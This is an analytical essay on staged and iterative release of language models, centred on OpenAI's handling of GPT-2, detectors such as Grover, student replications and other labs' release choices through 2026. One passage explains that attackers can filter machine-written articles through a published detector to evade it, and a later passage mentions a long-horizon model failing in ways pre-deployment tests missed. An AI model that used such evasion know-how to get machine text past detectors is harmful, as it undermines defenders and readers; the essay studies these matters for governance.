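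Defenders could try to detect fake text automatically, as Grover does, but its accuracy was below 92% in harder tests. When the generator was larger than the detector, accuracy fell below 81%. It stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, when the detector had seen only a few hundred examples from the attacker's model and nothing similar. The team also found that an attacker could run articles through the detector and keep only those that passed, and these were harder to catch unless the defenders retrained on many of them. Publishing a detector therefore lets attackers test their articles against it.

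Detectors that work on one kind of text may not work well on others. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) reports that Adelani and colleagues showed that people could use GPT-2 to write fake product reviews, and that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could detect them accurately. However, a Grover detector was 96% accurate at recognising news articles written by the full GPT-2.

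Even 92% accuracy would be too low for many purposes. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them written by machines, and the detector is right 92% of the time about both kinds. It will correctly flag 92 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 792 human-written ones, so about nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. Zellers and colleagues wanted people to check the results, partly for this reason.

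One of the Grover paper's experiments, however, supports staged release. When a detector's training set had between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover model, adding articles from the middle-sized one raised its accuracy to about 78%. Defenders can therefore prepare for a large model by training detectors on a smaller version, which is roughly what OpenAI hoped people would do with the smaller versions of GPT-2.

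Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a generator with its detector was any safer than giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that nobody should hand out machine guns, but said researchers should have access to them so that they could design better protection. His argument supports giving the full model to many researchers much more strongly than it supports letting anyone download it. Limiting access to researchers is hard, though. Zellers at first sent the largest Grover to researchers who emailed him, and his main check was to search for their names on Google.

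Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, raised a different problem the day after OpenAI's announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he guessed that training an equivalent would cost about $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay that, but small organisations that might help resist it could not. He thought the only practical defence was for a broad community to use the same tools.

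Shevlane and Dafoe reply that all possible wrongdoers matter, not only the most capable. A delay may do little to stop a government but still stop many fraudsters. They add that some defenders, such as Facebook, employ plenty of AI researchers and could work out the defences themselves. Overall, they think publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders "in a significant fraction of cases", but they call the analysis preliminary and leave out how openness benefits science and the economy. Howard was undecided, because he welcomed a couple of months of breathing room but also expected that withholding the model would leave people with fewer defences.

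That seems about right for GPT-2. The access argument gives good reason to object to OpenAI's choice of a handful of partners with limited terms, but little reason to publish everything on the first day.

### Control after a model leaves the laboratory

Other critics, at the business software company Salesforce, thought OpenAI was trying to control GPT-2 in the wrong place. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) argue in *Pretrained AI Models* that a model's effect on society depends largely on the people who adapt it.

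Adapting a model is easy because its early layers tend to learn general features of the data and its last layers learn the particular task. A user can keep the early layers unchanged and retrain only the last few. Within a year of BERT's release, people had adapted it for clinical medicine, patents and story writing. Other adaptations are harmful, such as DeepNude, an app developed from the image model pix2pix that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes. The paper compares these models to the Ford Model T, which American farmers used to power washing machines and saw wood. If the developer cannot foresee such uses, a careful decision at release will miss most of the consequences that matter.

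Varshney and colleagues also doubt that developers can restrain themselves. AI researchers compete on public leaderboards, and people pursuing a clear goal rarely stop to ask whether they should reach it. Holding back the weights doesn't slow the race, since knowing that something is possible often spurs others more than being told how to do it. Varshney and colleagues would rather have developers and users share responsibility, with post-release monitoring like that done by drug regulators.

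Their own figures suggest a different conclusion. Shevlane quotes their estimates that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while adapting BERT to a question-answering task cost $3. Other estimates for a model of GPT-2's size were much lower, but even Grover's $25,000 is more than 8,000 times the cost of that adaptation. Almost anyone can afford to adapt a model that few could afford to train. "Robin", from OpenAI's policy team, argued from the same facts that a developer who uploads the weights gives away its only opportunity to shape how people use the model. That opportunity lasts only until somebody else trains an equivalent model, but nobody who gets the model after the developer has a better one.

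A regulator can recall a drug because manufacturers and pharmacies control the supply, but nobody can recall published weights. Monitoring after release therefore suits hosted models better, yet Salesforce published the weights of a language model slightly larger than GPT-2 that September. All three of the paper's authors had worked on the Salesforce model. Shevlane finds their reasoning circular because they use the claim that researchers cannot hold back as a reason for not holding back.

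Developers can struggle to foresee how people will use a model. OpenAI worried about surveillance before its staged release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Robin told Shevlane that people then used CLIP to steer image generators, which had not been high on the company's list of concerns. This is a reason to expect surprises at every stage, and therefore to prefer stages that a developer can reverse.

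### Warnings as publicity

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to generate hype. OpenAI had briefed a few journalists in advance, which made the reaction worse. Shevlane quotes one researcher who asked colleagues to reflect on "how reporters knew about this work longer than other scientists". Another accused OpenAI of using the media to promote its model while giving access only to journalists, so that nobody could check whether it was better than competing models.

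Critics could point out that OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate, since it was moving away from being a non-profit in 2019 and needed to raise capital. The critics also feared for their own funding, because investors and governments may lose interest in the whole field if laboratories exaggerate what AI can do and then disappoint people. This has happened before, in what researchers call AI winters. One researcher compared each exaggeration to credit card debt that the industry would eventually have to repay.

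OpenAI did want attention. In January 2019, Cameron and his colleagues read a Google blog post that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model. They expected others to soon start discussing the technology and, as he told Shevlane, wanted to "try and frame this" first. But a company that sincerely wanted to warn people would also have sought attention. OpenAI wanted governments to monitor the effects of AI, and a conference paper was unlikely to reach them.

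Howard accepted that GPT-2 contained no great technical advance but thought the press was right to cover it. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it, and he had been warning about such models for some time without much effect. He thought people don't take this kind of risk seriously until they can see it.

The critics also had an interest to protect. Shevlane found that most AI researchers preferred to play down the pace of progress in public, and a doctoral student told him that they talked about the risks differently among themselves. Neither side's motives show whether the warning was accurate. One critic thought OpenAI had been right to withhold the model but had explained the decision badly and to the wrong audience. Briefing some independent researchers along with the journalists would have taken little effort and addressed much of the complaint.

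In 2026, when the AI laboratory Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, critics again suspected a company of calling its product dangerous to advertise it. The commercial motive is easier to see here than with GPT-2, because Anthropic sells access to its models and a reputation for power attracts customers. But Anthropic also gives up sales when it withholds a model from its customers, whereas OpenAI did not give up sales by withholding GPT-2. Evidence that outsiders can check is a better reply to the critics. For example, if a developer says that its model finds serious flaws in software, the software's makers can confirm whether the flaws are real without trusting the developer's motives. They still depend on the developer, however, to show them the model's failures as well as its successes.

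### False alarms and warning fatigue

Shevlane quotes a researcher who feared in 2020 that if AI researchers warned about human-level AI after every breakthrough, "people will just stop taking us seriously". If so, restricting a harmless model makes people pay less attention when a dangerous one appears.

Evidence from weather forecasting is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. But Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed people on the coast of the Carolinas after two hurricanes had threatened it in one summer, and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated.

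Both cases differ considerably from a model release. People in tornado country hear many warnings from one source and can learn how often it is wrong. AI developers have issued few warnings, and about very different models, to an audience that includes rival companies with their own reasons to ignore them. False alarms are also harder to recognise with AI. Everyone can see that a tornado didn't arrive, but if nobody misuses a restricted model, that may be because the restriction worked.

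A small calculation shows why the number of alarms matters. Suppose that listeners think a laboratory is equally likely to be careful or to be seeking publicity. They expect half of a careful laboratory's warnings to prove right, but only a tenth of a publicity-seeker's. After one false alarm, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) lowers their confidence that the laboratory is careful:

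(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%

After three false alarms in a row, it falls to 15%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a developer's credibility might survive one case like GPT-2 but be mostly lost if the developer treats every model the same way.

The loss of credibility is smaller if the laboratory admits beforehand that most of its precautions will prove unnecessary. If listeners expect only a fifth of a careful laboratory's warnings to prove right, one false alarm lowers their confidence from 50% to 47%. OpenAI did something like this when it called the GPT-2 decision an experiment and said that it might be wrong. But headlines tend to leave out such doubts, as TechCrunch's did in *OpenAI built a text generator so good, it's considered too dangerous to release* (2019), and a laboratory can't rely on readers to remember the caveats.

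A little false-alarm fatigue would be enough to defeat the argument for practising on safe models. In the earlier example, a fall of one percentage point in the chance of holding back the later model did twice as much harm as the delay itself. The weather studies don't show whether one false alarm affects a company that much, but they are a reason to keep restrictions rare and to announce plainly when a feared harm has not appeared, as OpenAI did in November 2019.

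### The attraction of a secret model

Connor Leahy's attempt to copy GPT-2 suggests that secrecy can also attract the wrong people. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made the model "a myth", something magical and scary. He expected this to put off established researchers, who had reputations to protect. But it attracted him, because he thought of himself as a hacker and found forbidden things more enticing.

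If he is right, withholding a model leaves the attempts to build it to the people who care least about the developer's reasons, because cautious people won't try. That would make the unilateralist's curse worse, since the most defiant group would face less competition for the attention that comes with publishing first.

Leahy is only one person, though, and the mystique was not his only reason for the project, which Google's free computing power also made possible. The attraction came from the announcement as much as from the withholding. A laboratory that secretly delayed a model would create no mystique, but it would also set no example for other laboratories. A developer that wants to set an example without creating mystique could at least describe its model in less exciting terms. OpenAI chose to illustrate GPT-2 with a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which was likely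 to excite the public.

### Choosing who gets early access

Limited access gives an advantage to those who receive it. The chosen researchers can publish the first findings on a famous model, and a company with early access can build products or defences before its competitors. Outsiders must then rely on these groups for their picture of the risks, but they may hesitate to criticise a developer that could exclude them from the next release.

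OpenAI itself approved each research project on GPT-2 and named only four partner groups, deliberately including some from outside technical fields. Robin told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a lot with detecting machine-written text but, unlike disinformation experts, had no idea how somebody might use it to topple a government in East Africa. That is a fair reason to choose partners by expertise, but it doesn't explain why there were so few. Shevlane concludes that the staged release would have been stronger with a better way to let researchers study the model.

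Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) suggested in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* that a review board could decide which researchers get access to a model. The board could give access to the developer's critics and its competitors' customers, and researchers who reported problems would not have to fear losing access to the next model. It would also weaken the charge that developers withhold models for publicity, since a developer could no longer give first access to the people most likely to be impressed.

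Whether this works depends on what the board can make a developer do. Before Salesforce published its language model in 2019, it consulted the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that had helped OpenAI hold its dinner on publication norms. Salesforce wrote in its paper that the process drew on "a broad set of values from across society", but a member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that its member organisations had taken no part. The staff gave Salesforce a list of questions to consider and made no recommendation about release. Salesforce answered the questions but kept its answers confidential. A board that chose early users would need more authority than that, including the right to see the model, publish its reasons, and admit people the developer would have refused. Unless a government required it, developers would have to grant these powers voluntarily, and a developer would have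 less reason to agree the more it had to hide.

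## The case for learning by releasing early

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that developers learn more about safety by watching people use a model. Review boards and research partners mostly find the problems they think to look for, so, in the supporters' view, tests before release miss uses that nobody imagined. They also argue that society adapts better to small steps, and that when a developer holds its systems back, the public faces a larger jump once it releases one. OpenAI, which had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, became a leading advocate of this view.

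### What GPT-3's users taught OpenAI

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, the much stronger successor to GPT-2, through an API. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had designed its rules and detection tools for the dangers it anticipated, such as misleading political content. The company caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, but for a much wider range of purposes than that, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

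OpenAI initially capped the length of the text GPT-3 could produce because people in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It later ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the caps hardly affected how often users broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

OpenAI reported these findings about a product it was selling and gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases. But it had little to gain from admitting that it had aimed a safeguard at the wrong thing. It also learned this without a sudden public launch. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and OpenAI kept a waiting list until it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

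Shevlane found a related change in the risks OpenAI considered. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 listed risky uses that it had not raised with GPT-2, such as sorting tweets by political sentiment, extracting personal information and diagnosing illness. GPT-2 could probably have done many of these things too. Shevlane attributes the change to OpenAI now having to approve or reject each application that customers wanted to build, whereas a developer deciding only whether to publish a model has little use for fine distinctions. He concedes that GPT-3 was also more capable and that OpenAI had had longer to think.

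This is some of the better evidence that how a developer releases models can make it think harder about safety, but it supports hosted access more than quick release. OpenAI had to search the internet for traces of how people used GPT-2, whereas it could see what GPT-3's users did and stop them. However, banning a use that customers had already built a business on would be costly.

### Small steps and larger jumps

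Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the broader argument in a 2021 panel discussion that Shevlane quotes. Altman rejected building a very powerful AI "in a vacuum" and launching it once its makers were sure it was safe. He wanted developers to deploy systems in steps and always be able to pull them back. In a comment to the US government on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) repeated its earlier view that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

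Holding models back makes the jumps between releases larger if a developer skips some models, but not if it delays every model by the same amount. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months, each ten points better than the last on some scale. If it delays every model by three months, the public still gets a ten-point improvement every four months. If it releases only every second model, the public gets a twenty-point improvement every eight months. A steady delay does slow feedback, because the laboratory may be well into training the next model before users find the faults in the previous one.

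GPT-2's release actually made the steps smaller, since OpenAI could have published the full model on the first day.

### Two accounts of GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a different account of the GPT-2 release in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, to arrive in a single moment that separated toy systems from world-changing ones. On that view, people can't learn much from ordinary use of today's systems and can only practise for that moment, by treating those systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had approached GPT-2 this way.

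It now saw AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage objected publicly within days. He had worked on the GPT-2 release, later led OpenAI's policy research, and was first author of its 2022 post on the lessons of deployment, so he was not opposed to releasing models. In a reply on X, reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of the caution around the release had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

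The record mostly supports him. When OpenAI released the third version of GPT-2 in August 2019, it published what it had learned about how convincing and how detectable the model's text was. In its 2024 comment to the government, OpenAI described the GPT-2 release just before praising iterative deployment, and said it had become confident enough to release the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. A year later, it presented the same release as the product of an outlook it had abandoned.

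Jack Clark's memory of the period also fits badly with OpenAI's 2025 account. In Clark (2024), *Import AI 375*, the full version of his retrospective on GPT-2, he recalls that the company had begun measuring how models improve with size. When its staff looked at GPT-2, they also saw the successors they could build by scaling it up. Their worry came from steady improvement rather than from expecting a sudden leap.

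OpenAI's account is partly right, though. Cameron's symbolic reason for withholding the model was a form of practice, but it depended on expecting fast progress. Brundage's version also slightly simplifies the beginning, because OpenAI had not announced any later stages in February 2019.

### What a good outcome proves

Brundage also thought the caution was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He is right that a harmless outcome doesn't settle whether it was. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a delay would prevent that harm but cause 2 units of its own. The delay is justified because the expected harm without it is 5 units, yet 95 times out of 100 it will look silly because nothing would have happened anyway.

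The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He supports iterative deployment for now, with precautions, but thinks people are judging GPT-2 with hindsight. Nobody in February 2019 understood what the full model would do in public, and he says the purpose of going step by step is to find out while the developer can still turn the model off. OpenAI could do that only with the versions of GPT-2 it had not yet published.

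Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as calling its earlier caution "disproportionate" rather than "outsized", so the company seems to have published more than one version of the disputed passage. "Outsized" is a bit gentler, but both words suggest that OpenAI had been too careful.

### Forecasts right in kind and wrong in timing

Clark is more critical of the 2019 decision than Brundage is. He reviewed the misuses OpenAI had predicted and found that all had happened, but mostly much later and with much better systems. They had also done less damage than he expected. In 2024, he thought the most disruptive use of language models so far was mass-producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

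He attributes part of the error to OpenAI's idea of who would misuse the technology. Its staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with it, but few groups in the world have that much skill and money. Misuse spread widely only once products such as ChatGPT made the models easy to use. This supports the case for early release, since it suggests that it is hard to guess from inside a laboratory who will misuse a model. It also complicates that case, because developers learn most from the simple products that bring in ordinary users, and those products make misuse easy.

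Clark regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments to support each warning. The company had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, for example, but had not tested its claim that people could use GPT-2 to impersonate others. He also suspects that simply publishing the model would have led to fewer copies, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Shevlane's interviews partly support this, although the Grover team and the Brown students also wanted a model to study.

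Clark doubts that control could have lasted in any case. He puts the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019, on a generous estimate, and $500 in 2024. This fall in cost is a good argument against trying to keep such a model secret for years, but a weaker one against a nine-month delay, which was only meant to gain time.

His essay does not solve the timing problem. A developer that knows a danger will come, but not when, can restrict too early and look foolish, or wait for evidence from users and restrict too late. Clark concluded that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Such monitoring is useful whichever mistake a developer is more likely to make.

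### CLIP and the uses nobody planned for

Both sides can cite CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-caption model, as evidence. OpenAI released it in stages in 2021 and was surprised when people used it to steer image generators. Longer internal study might never have revealed this use, because it depended on outsiders combining CLIP with other software.

A cautious developer would see the same surprise as a warning. OpenAI had published CLIP's weights, so it could not have withdrawn the model if the unexpected use had been harmful. OpenAI told researchers in the model's documentation, copied in Hugging Face's *CLIP (OpenAI model for timm)*, to study CLIP's capabilities carefully in each setting before deploying it there, but it could not make them do so.

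Restricting what users can do with a model also limits what its developer learns from them. Hosted access would have kept CLIP under OpenAI's control, but users might not have discovered that it could steer an image generator. To do this, a program typically adjusts a picture repeatedly in the direction that raises CLIP's score, and working out that direction normally requires the weights.

A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, *In response to “On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models”* (2021), suggests a compromise in which auditors and some researchers could see a model's internal workings while other users see only its outputs. Researchers could also send in analyses for the developer to run, as they sometimes do with health records. Releasing CLIP this way would probably have revealed fewer surprises than publishing it did, but the developer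 could have responded to them.

### Who must show what before the next step

*Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks laboratories to start with a narrow release and use it to find and fix problems, which is also how OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Both also agree that tests are weak, but the post concludes that staged release matters more when laboratories are bad at assessing risk beforehand, while OpenAI concludes that it needs to learn from real use.

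Brundage objected mainly to where OpenAI placed the burden of proof. He thought its passage on GPT-2 implied that a developer should keep shipping unless it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and he called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. His criticism is too harsh for the document as a whole, since OpenAI also wrote in it that it aimed to reduce risks before they fully develop. But he was right that, in the GPT-2 passage, OpenAI gave developers no credit for acting on a risk that did not materialise.

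The burden of proof matters most when tests are poor. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and its tests would find that ability 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

A developer that releases models unless someone has shown a danger would release this one. A developer that wants the risk below 1% would wait or take a smaller step. If the tests caught 95% of such abilities, a clean result would leave a risk of about 0.6%, and both developers would release it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better testing could settle much of this dispute without anyone changing their principles.

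Commercial pressure is one reason the burden shouldn't fall entirely on the people who are worried. Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2022 post on lessons from deployment, left OpenAI in 2024 and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Nolan recalls. He was one insider in a bitter dispute, but his complaint shows that a company can have years of contact with users and still lose the habits this contact is supposed to build.

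### Whether lessons from weak models carry over

Releasing one model to learn about the next works only if the two are similar enough. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from its earlier ones. Mowshowitz expects some abrupt changes, after which old safeguards will stop working. He thinks iterative deployment is valuable only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

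OpenAI concedes part of this. It wrote in 2025 that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It had also said in an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander is unimpressed by this promise to behave well at some unspecified later point. He says OpenAI's supporters might argue that AI does no serious harm until it reaches a specific level, so a company can reasonably move fast first and become careful later. If that is true, it undermines the case for learning from use, because a string of harmless models would reveal little about where the dangerous level is. Those models could still teach a developer how to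 monitor users and respond to misuse.

Even if every new model carried the same risk, a record of safe releases would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A developer whose models each had a one-in-four chance of causing a disaster would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten releases without one. When each model is more capable than the last, ten safe releases are even weaker evidence that the eleventh will be safe.

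### OpenAI's position in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI limited access to the full cyber abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. It had allowed for this in its 2025 document, where it wrote that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, and that it might then limit the model to trusted users or release things the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI restricted Astra because of abilities it had assessed as dangerous, whereas its 2019 case against releasing GPT-2 had been largely a forecast. The restriction therefore doesn't show that OpenAI now favours practising on models that are probably safe, and the company does not seem to have withdrawn its 2025 account of GPT-2.

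In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI said its experience with a model designed to work on tasks for a long time had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. A few people inside the company had been using the model, and it failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

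Using the model revealed what the tests had missed, as OpenAI's argument predicts. But only a small group was using it, before any public release, and OpenAI could stop it when something went wrong. That is much closer to what Brundage defended than to the idea that caution and deployment belong to different eras. Since the tests missed the problem, it is also riskier to wait for tests to show a danger before restricting a model.

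## Whether other laboratories followed OpenAI in 2019 and 2020

Within a year of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, seven other teams had built language models and held back all or part of them. But two groups published models of GPT-2's full size before OpenAI did, and one of the seven teams stopped holding its model back at about the same time.

Some of the teams explained their reasons in public, but most of the evidence about those reasons comes from Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. For two of the models below, the explanation comes from "Cameron", the senior OpenAI member he interviewed.

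| Laboratory | Model | Date | What it held back | Reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own version of GPT-2 | May 2019 | Larger versions | Wanted to keep in step with OpenAI | Courtesy |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover | May 2019 | The larger generators, until September | Some colleagues thought them dangerous | Courtesy |
| Facebook and Harvard | A text generator with 1.4 billion parameters | June 2019 | Weights | Risk, according to Shevlane | Uncertain |
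| AI21 Labs | HAIM | August 2019 | Anything above 345 million parameters | Respect for OpenAI's judgement | Courtesy |
| NVIDIA | Megatron | August 2019 | Weights | Fear of bad press, according to Cameron | Publicity |
| Students at Brown University | OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | Nothing | | |
| Salesforce | CTRL | September 2019 | Nothing | | |
| Microsoft | DialoGPT | November 2019 | Some code for generating text | The model might offend people | Risk |
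| Google | Meena | January 2020 | Weights and a public demonstration | Safety and bias | Risk |
| Microsoft | Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Weights | Dangers of text generation, according to Cameron | Risk, second-hand |

### The teams that waited for OpenAI

Hugging Face made a chatbot in 2019 and was publicly committed to open-source AI. It trained its own version of GPT-2 shortly after OpenAI's announcement, and said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One interviewee from the company told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The company also assumed that OpenAI would publish soon, so it expected to lose little by waiting. According to Crootof, Hugging Face also described how people could misuse its chatbot and suggested ways to recognise misleading chatbots made by others.

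AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, openly disagreed with OpenAI. It thought people were giving too much weight to fake news and too little to the benefits of helping people write, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. But it expressed "much respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues" and said it would follow their lead for now. It released only a small version of its text generator, the same size as the GPT-2 and Grover models that were already public.

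Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, also thought the danger was under control, because his team had built a detector. Shevlane got the impression that Zellers would have been happy to publish the largest generator at once, but he held it back because publishing might "rub people the wrong way". Other language researchers had told Zellers they considered such models dangerous, and he had heard that people at a recent workshop had said the same.

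His team followed OpenAI only in part. It published all the code for training Grover, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2. It also published detectors of every size, and since each detector is an adapted generator, Shevlane wonders whether an attacker could have recovered a generator from a detector. Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, so a Grover model was probably more dangerous than a GPT-2 model of the same size. The team released the largest Grover in September 2019, two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. It said this would do little harm now that others had published similar models.

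AI21 and Zellers are the best evidence that a norm was forming, because they held their models back even though they thought OpenAI was too worried. A laboratory that shared OpenAI's fears would have done so whether or not anyone expected it to. These two must have cared what their colleagues thought. But they were following only one company's timetable for one kind of model, and OpenAI would soon complete that timetable. Nothing they said committed them to delaying a model of their own that OpenAI had no view about.

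### What the large companies held back

NVIDIA, which sells the chips that most AI researchers train on, built a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company split the 8.3-billion-parameter model across many chips because it was too large for the memory of one. The model was trained on 512 chips and beat the previous best results on two standard language tests. NVIDIA published the code but not the weights. Cameron told Shevlane that the company wanted to avoid bad press after OpenAI's warnings.

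The code made it considerably easier to train such a model. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students, told Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could use it to do so. A company worried about propaganda would have hesitated to publish the code as well as the weights, but one worried about press coverage had less reason to withhold the code, because a downloadable model that writes fake news would attract much more attention than a method for dividing up matrix multiplications. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to publish the code, since people who used it would need a lot of NVIDIA's chips.

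Microsoft's restriction on DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, was even weaker. The company published the model without the small piece of code that turns its predictions into replies, warned that those replies could be offensive or biased, and left users to write the code. Replacements were easy to find, and one of the researchers linked to some on the model's page. The restriction looks more like a way to pass responsibility to users than a serious attempt to stop them from using the chatbot.

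Google gave the clearest public reason of any large company for holding back a model. When it announced Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, it said it was not yet offering a demonstration because safety and bias were still a challenge. It was weighing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights and might publish them in the coming months. Google seems to have worried about what the chatbot might say to people, whereas OpenAI had worried mainly about people misusing GPT-2.

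Facebook's case is harder to interpret. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues built a generator about as large as the full GPT-2 to test detectors of machine-written text in *Real or Fake* (2019). The detectors were 88% to 94% accurate on news text from a generator of the size they had trained on, but about 65% accurate on text from the new one, which was seven times larger. That drop would be a sensible reason to keep the large generator private, but the team may simply have seen no need to publish a model built to test detectors.

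Shevlane cites a July 2019 press report that Facebook withheld the code for Pluribus, an AI that beat top human players at poker, because people could use it to cheat online. Facebook may have been copying OpenAI's caution, but Pluribus has little in common with GPT-2, and the company may have noticed an obvious problem on its own.

Google's Meena and Microsoft's Turing-NLG came out after OpenAI had published the full GPT-2, so neither company could have been waiting for OpenAI to go first. If they held back because of risk, these two cases are better evidence of a lasting habit than Hugging Face's or AI21's. But they also have the least testimony, because Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind the large companies' models, and the companies had made their decisions quietly.

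He thinks companies were able to hold back partly because they are bureaucracies. Unlike most university departments, industrial laboratories review their researchers' papers before publication and can block them. "Campbell", a doctoral student in Europe, imagined a company telling its staff, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". Companies also employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff, whose job is to worry about what the company publishes. Cameron was in touch with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which makes his second-hand account of Turing-NLG more credible.

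Companies can use the same authority to hide risks. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to delay publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards. Many outsiders suspected Google wanted to suppress the discussion, and Gebru left the company over the dispute.

### The copy from Brown University

In August 2019, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* gave as its first lesson that coordination is "difficult, but possible". The company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI said these conversations were awkward because people had to talk candidly about unreleased systems and it was often unclear whom to approach.

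The claim was out of date by 22 August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. On most tests it was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the half-size version that OpenAI had just released. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that delaying a model's release works only if the model is hard to copy and copying it takes specialised knowledge. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students who had never worked on language models before, so they concluded that an overwhelming number of people could do the same. They also repeated Zellers's argument that defenders need a generator to detect its output.

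The students had built their model by modifying Grover's training code, and they kept most of its settings. So while the Grover team was withholding its own largest generator, it had given others much of what they needed to publish one. Leahy had likewise published his training code before he decided not to release his full-size copy of GPT-2, and he said in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the code should run without changes. By then he had also published a model slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 available from OpenAI.

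OpenAI might have been able to change the minds of the students, Gokaslan and Cohen, as its allies changed Leahy's. Leahy's email had quickly led to a video call. Gokaslan and Cohen emailed some of GPT-2's creators several times with technical questions but got no answer, and they never approached the policy team. In a better-organised effort, OpenAI would have treated technical questions about a withheld model as a sign that somebody was building a copy.

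### What it cost to copy GPT-2

The cost of replication determines how many groups have to cooperate. Estimates for the two student projects differ enormously:

| Project | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy's copy | about $43,000 | Donated computing |
| The Brown copy, one attempt | about $50,000 | The market value of the computing |
| The Brown copy, whole project | about $500,000 | Ten models, each trained a little differently |
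| A cheaper version of the Brown copy | under $10,000 | One model, trained slowly for over a month |

In the title of their post, Gokaslan and Cohen told readers that they could replicate GPT-2 too. The post at first included the $500,000 figure, and one reader replied that this was true if you had a spare $500,000. The students removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. The best of their ten models was the first, so most of the computing was wasted. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have replicated GPT-2 for under $10,000 and that the model was therefore badly suited to staged release.

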